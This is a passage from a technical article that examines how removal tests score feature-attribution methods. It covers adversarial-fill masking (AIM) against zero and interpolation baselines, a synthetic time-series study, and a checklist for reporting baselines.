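x_adv ← Π(x_adv + α · sign(gradient of the loss)).

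The loss is larger when the model gives the true class a lower probability, so each step moves every feature in the direction that hurts the correct answer. α is the step size, and Π pulls the copy back if it has moved more than a distance ε from the original. AIM then removes features by copying their values from the adversarial version:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · x_adv,

where M is 1 for a removed feature and 0 for the others.

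They compared AIM with zeros and with an extension of noisy linear imputation to sound and EEG. There were 48 settings: 9 for images, 12 for audio and 27 for EEG. The method that came out as most faithful depended on the fill:

| Data | AIM | Interpolation | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Audio waveforms | absolute gradients | absolute Integrated Gradients | absolute Integrated Gradients |
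| Audio spectrograms | absolute SmoothGrad | plain gradients | SmoothGrad |
| EEG channels | squared SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG time windows | squared SmoothGrad | absolute gradient × input | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG frequencies | plain gradients | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

AIM's results differ from those of zero masking in every row, while interpolation's agree with them in four. Some of the differences are tiny. On images, AIM puts SmoothGrad-CAM++ ahead of Grad-CAM (both make coarse heatmaps from a network's late layers) by 0.538 to 0.533, a gap far smaller than the variation between datasets and models. On spectrograms, the reversal is large. Absolute SmoothGrad scores 0.431 and plain gradients 0.003 under AIM, but 0.374 and 0.657 under interpolation.

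Each score is the area between the two removal curves, divided by the drop from masking everything. For the audit's single masking level, the score would be (44 − 40)/(90 − 10) = 0.05.

Hsieh and colleagues also use this score in their random-attribution check. A random ranking should score zero, and they treat a larger value as a sign that the fill is biased. AIM's random scores were generally the closest to zero. However, this check can't detect the problem in the audit, because the top and bottom 30% of a random ranking are both random samples. The expected gap between them is zero even if the fill ruins every prediction. On images, the random score under zeros was indeed −0.001.

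The drop under most-relevant-first removal is more informative. With zero masking, the random ranking scored 0.763 on this measure and Grad-CAM scored 0.762, even though Grad-CAM ranked best on images under zero masking. Its advantage came entirely from least-relevant-first removal, where accuracy fell much less than with random removal. Under AIM, the random ranking scored 0.527 and Grad-CAM scored 0.724, so most-relevant-first removal did separate the two.

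The random scores under zeros were larger on EEG, for example 0.126 for time windows. But by the paper's definitions, this score, the area between the curves, must equal the most-relevant-first score plus the least-relevant-first score minus 1. The published values for those two are 0.521 and 0.460, which gives −0.019, not 0.126. Adding up absolute gaps, so that chance differences in both directions count as positive, could produce this discrepancy. Until someone explains it, the EEG figures are weak evidence of bias in zero masking.

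Hsieh and colleagues then tested whether the two removal orders ranked the attribution methods alike. They report that AIM gave the highest rank correlation in 30 of the 48 settings, interpolation in 10 and setting inputs to zero in 8, though their detailed audio results give one more to AIM and one fewer to interpolation. When inputs were set to zero, the correlation was negative for six of the nine image models, so methods that did well in one order tended to do badly in the other.

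They warn that consistent rankings can still be biased. Interpolation, for instance, can produce them by leaving useful content in place.

### Are adversarial values neutral?

Adversarial values are chosen to count against the true class, so they aren't neutral for the model. Hsieh and colleagues set ε so that replacing every feature lowers accuracy to about chance, and they take this to mean that the predictive information is gone. But a neutral fill would make the model unsure, whereas a model with ten classes also scores 10% if it is confidently wrong on nine photographs out of ten.

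The values also depend on the content they replace, so a masked picture can still contain most of the original. AIM measures how easily each region can mislead the model, which isn't quite the same as how much the model relied on that region.

Suppose f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ and the adversarial copy moves each feature by 0.1 in the direction that lowers f. Replacing x₁ lowers the output by 0.2, and replacing x₂ lowers it by 0.3, whatever their original values. The best ranking under AIM therefore orders features by the absolute size of their weights, as absolute gradients do in a linear model. Plain gradients rank x₂ last because its weight is negative.

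Absolute or squared gradients ranked first under AIM for four of the six kinds of data. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that a gradient's size often reflects the model's sensitivity better than its sign does. AIM would tend to rank these methods first whether or not that conclusion is true.

AIM is still useful as a second or third fill because it leaves no black patches and has a different weakness from zero. It requires the model's gradients and a separate adversarial copy of each input. Hsieh and colleagues didn't test it on transformers or language models.

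### Looking at each class

The average in the audit could also combine two very different groups of classes:

| Classes | Top-ranked 30% | Random 30% | Lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes | 5% | 15% | 13% |
| The other five | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| All ten | 40% | 45% | 44% |

The whole 5-point advantage over random comes from half the classes, and the test gives no information about the ranking in the other half. Making a table like this requires no new runs of the model. The class-adjusted score described earlier summarizes the table in one number, and the KL measure shows whether masked predictions are concentrated in a few classes, such as "truck".

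### Do removal tests find the true features?

Baer and colleagues investigated that question with synthetic time series in which they knew the important sections. Each series had 150 time points of random noise, with a pattern added at a random position: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In each of the eight datasets, the two classes had the same pattern but differed in either its height (1 or 2) or its length (30 or 60 points). They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each dataset, and 15 of the 16 networks reached at least 90% accuracy.

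They computed attributions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and feature occlusion, and scored them in two ways. One was the degradation score from their earlier study, with removed points set to zero (the average of each series after standardisation) or to noise. The other measured how well high attributions picked out the points in the pattern, adjusted so that random attributions score 0 and perfect ones 1.

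The two scores often favoured opposite classes. Attributions matched the true location better for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets. The degradation score was better for the other class in six. For example, these are the results for feature occlusion on the ResNet, with zeros and sine waves of different heights:

| Class | Match with the true location | Degradation score |
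|---|---|---|
| Height 1 | 0.308 | 0.561 |
| Height 2 | 0.681 | 0.231 |

Within each class and dataset, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. A series with a good degradation score was therefore hardly more likely to have attributions in the right place.

The removal test could still have been right, because Baer and colleagues knew where the pattern was but not which part of it the network used. A network can recognise a level shift from the jump at its edge and ignore the flat section. A faithful heatmap would then mark only the edge. The results with noise were often similar to those with zeros, so the choice of zero can't explain all of the disagreement. In the four datasets with patterns of different lengths, Baer and colleagues also removed twice as many points from one class as from the other, which may have added to the difference between classes.

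A better synthetic test establishes what the model uses as well as what the data contains. Sarpong and Commey describe one that Bastings and colleagues developed for text. The tester adds a known shortcut to the training data, such as a word that always appears with one class, and confirms that the trained model relies on it. A faithful attribution method should then rank that word near the top. The test gives a known answer only for a simple shortcut.

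### What to report about the baseline

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions. Two of the items require researchers to state the baseline and what it means for a feature to be absent. They argue that a result's dependence on the baseline is a fault only if the researchers leave the baseline unnamed or present the result as the only correct one.

Naming the baseline as "zero" isn't enough, because that can mean black, mid-grey or the freezing point of water. A paper should state four things:

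- the value itself, for each channel or column if they differ
- what that value is in the original units, such as a colour, a temperature or a sound level
- whether the replacement happens before or after normalisation
- why this model should treat the value as absence

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) covers most of this for images. It replaces removed pixels with "the channel-wise mean of the normalized backbone input", and for a second test it specifies a fill before normalisation. Printing the mean's value would clarify whether it was taken over the whole dataset, which would put it close to zero, or over each image, which would make it vary from picture to picture.

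The fourth item needs evidence about the model. An invented statement for a photograph classifier might read: "We set removed pixels to 0 after normalisation, which is the average colour of the training photographs (red 0.485, green 0.456, blue 0.406 on a scale from 0 to 1). We trained the model on photographs with up to half their patches, chosen at random, set to this colour. Given an image filled with this colour, the model gives no class a probability above 0.15." If zero was used only because it was the software's default, the paper should say so.
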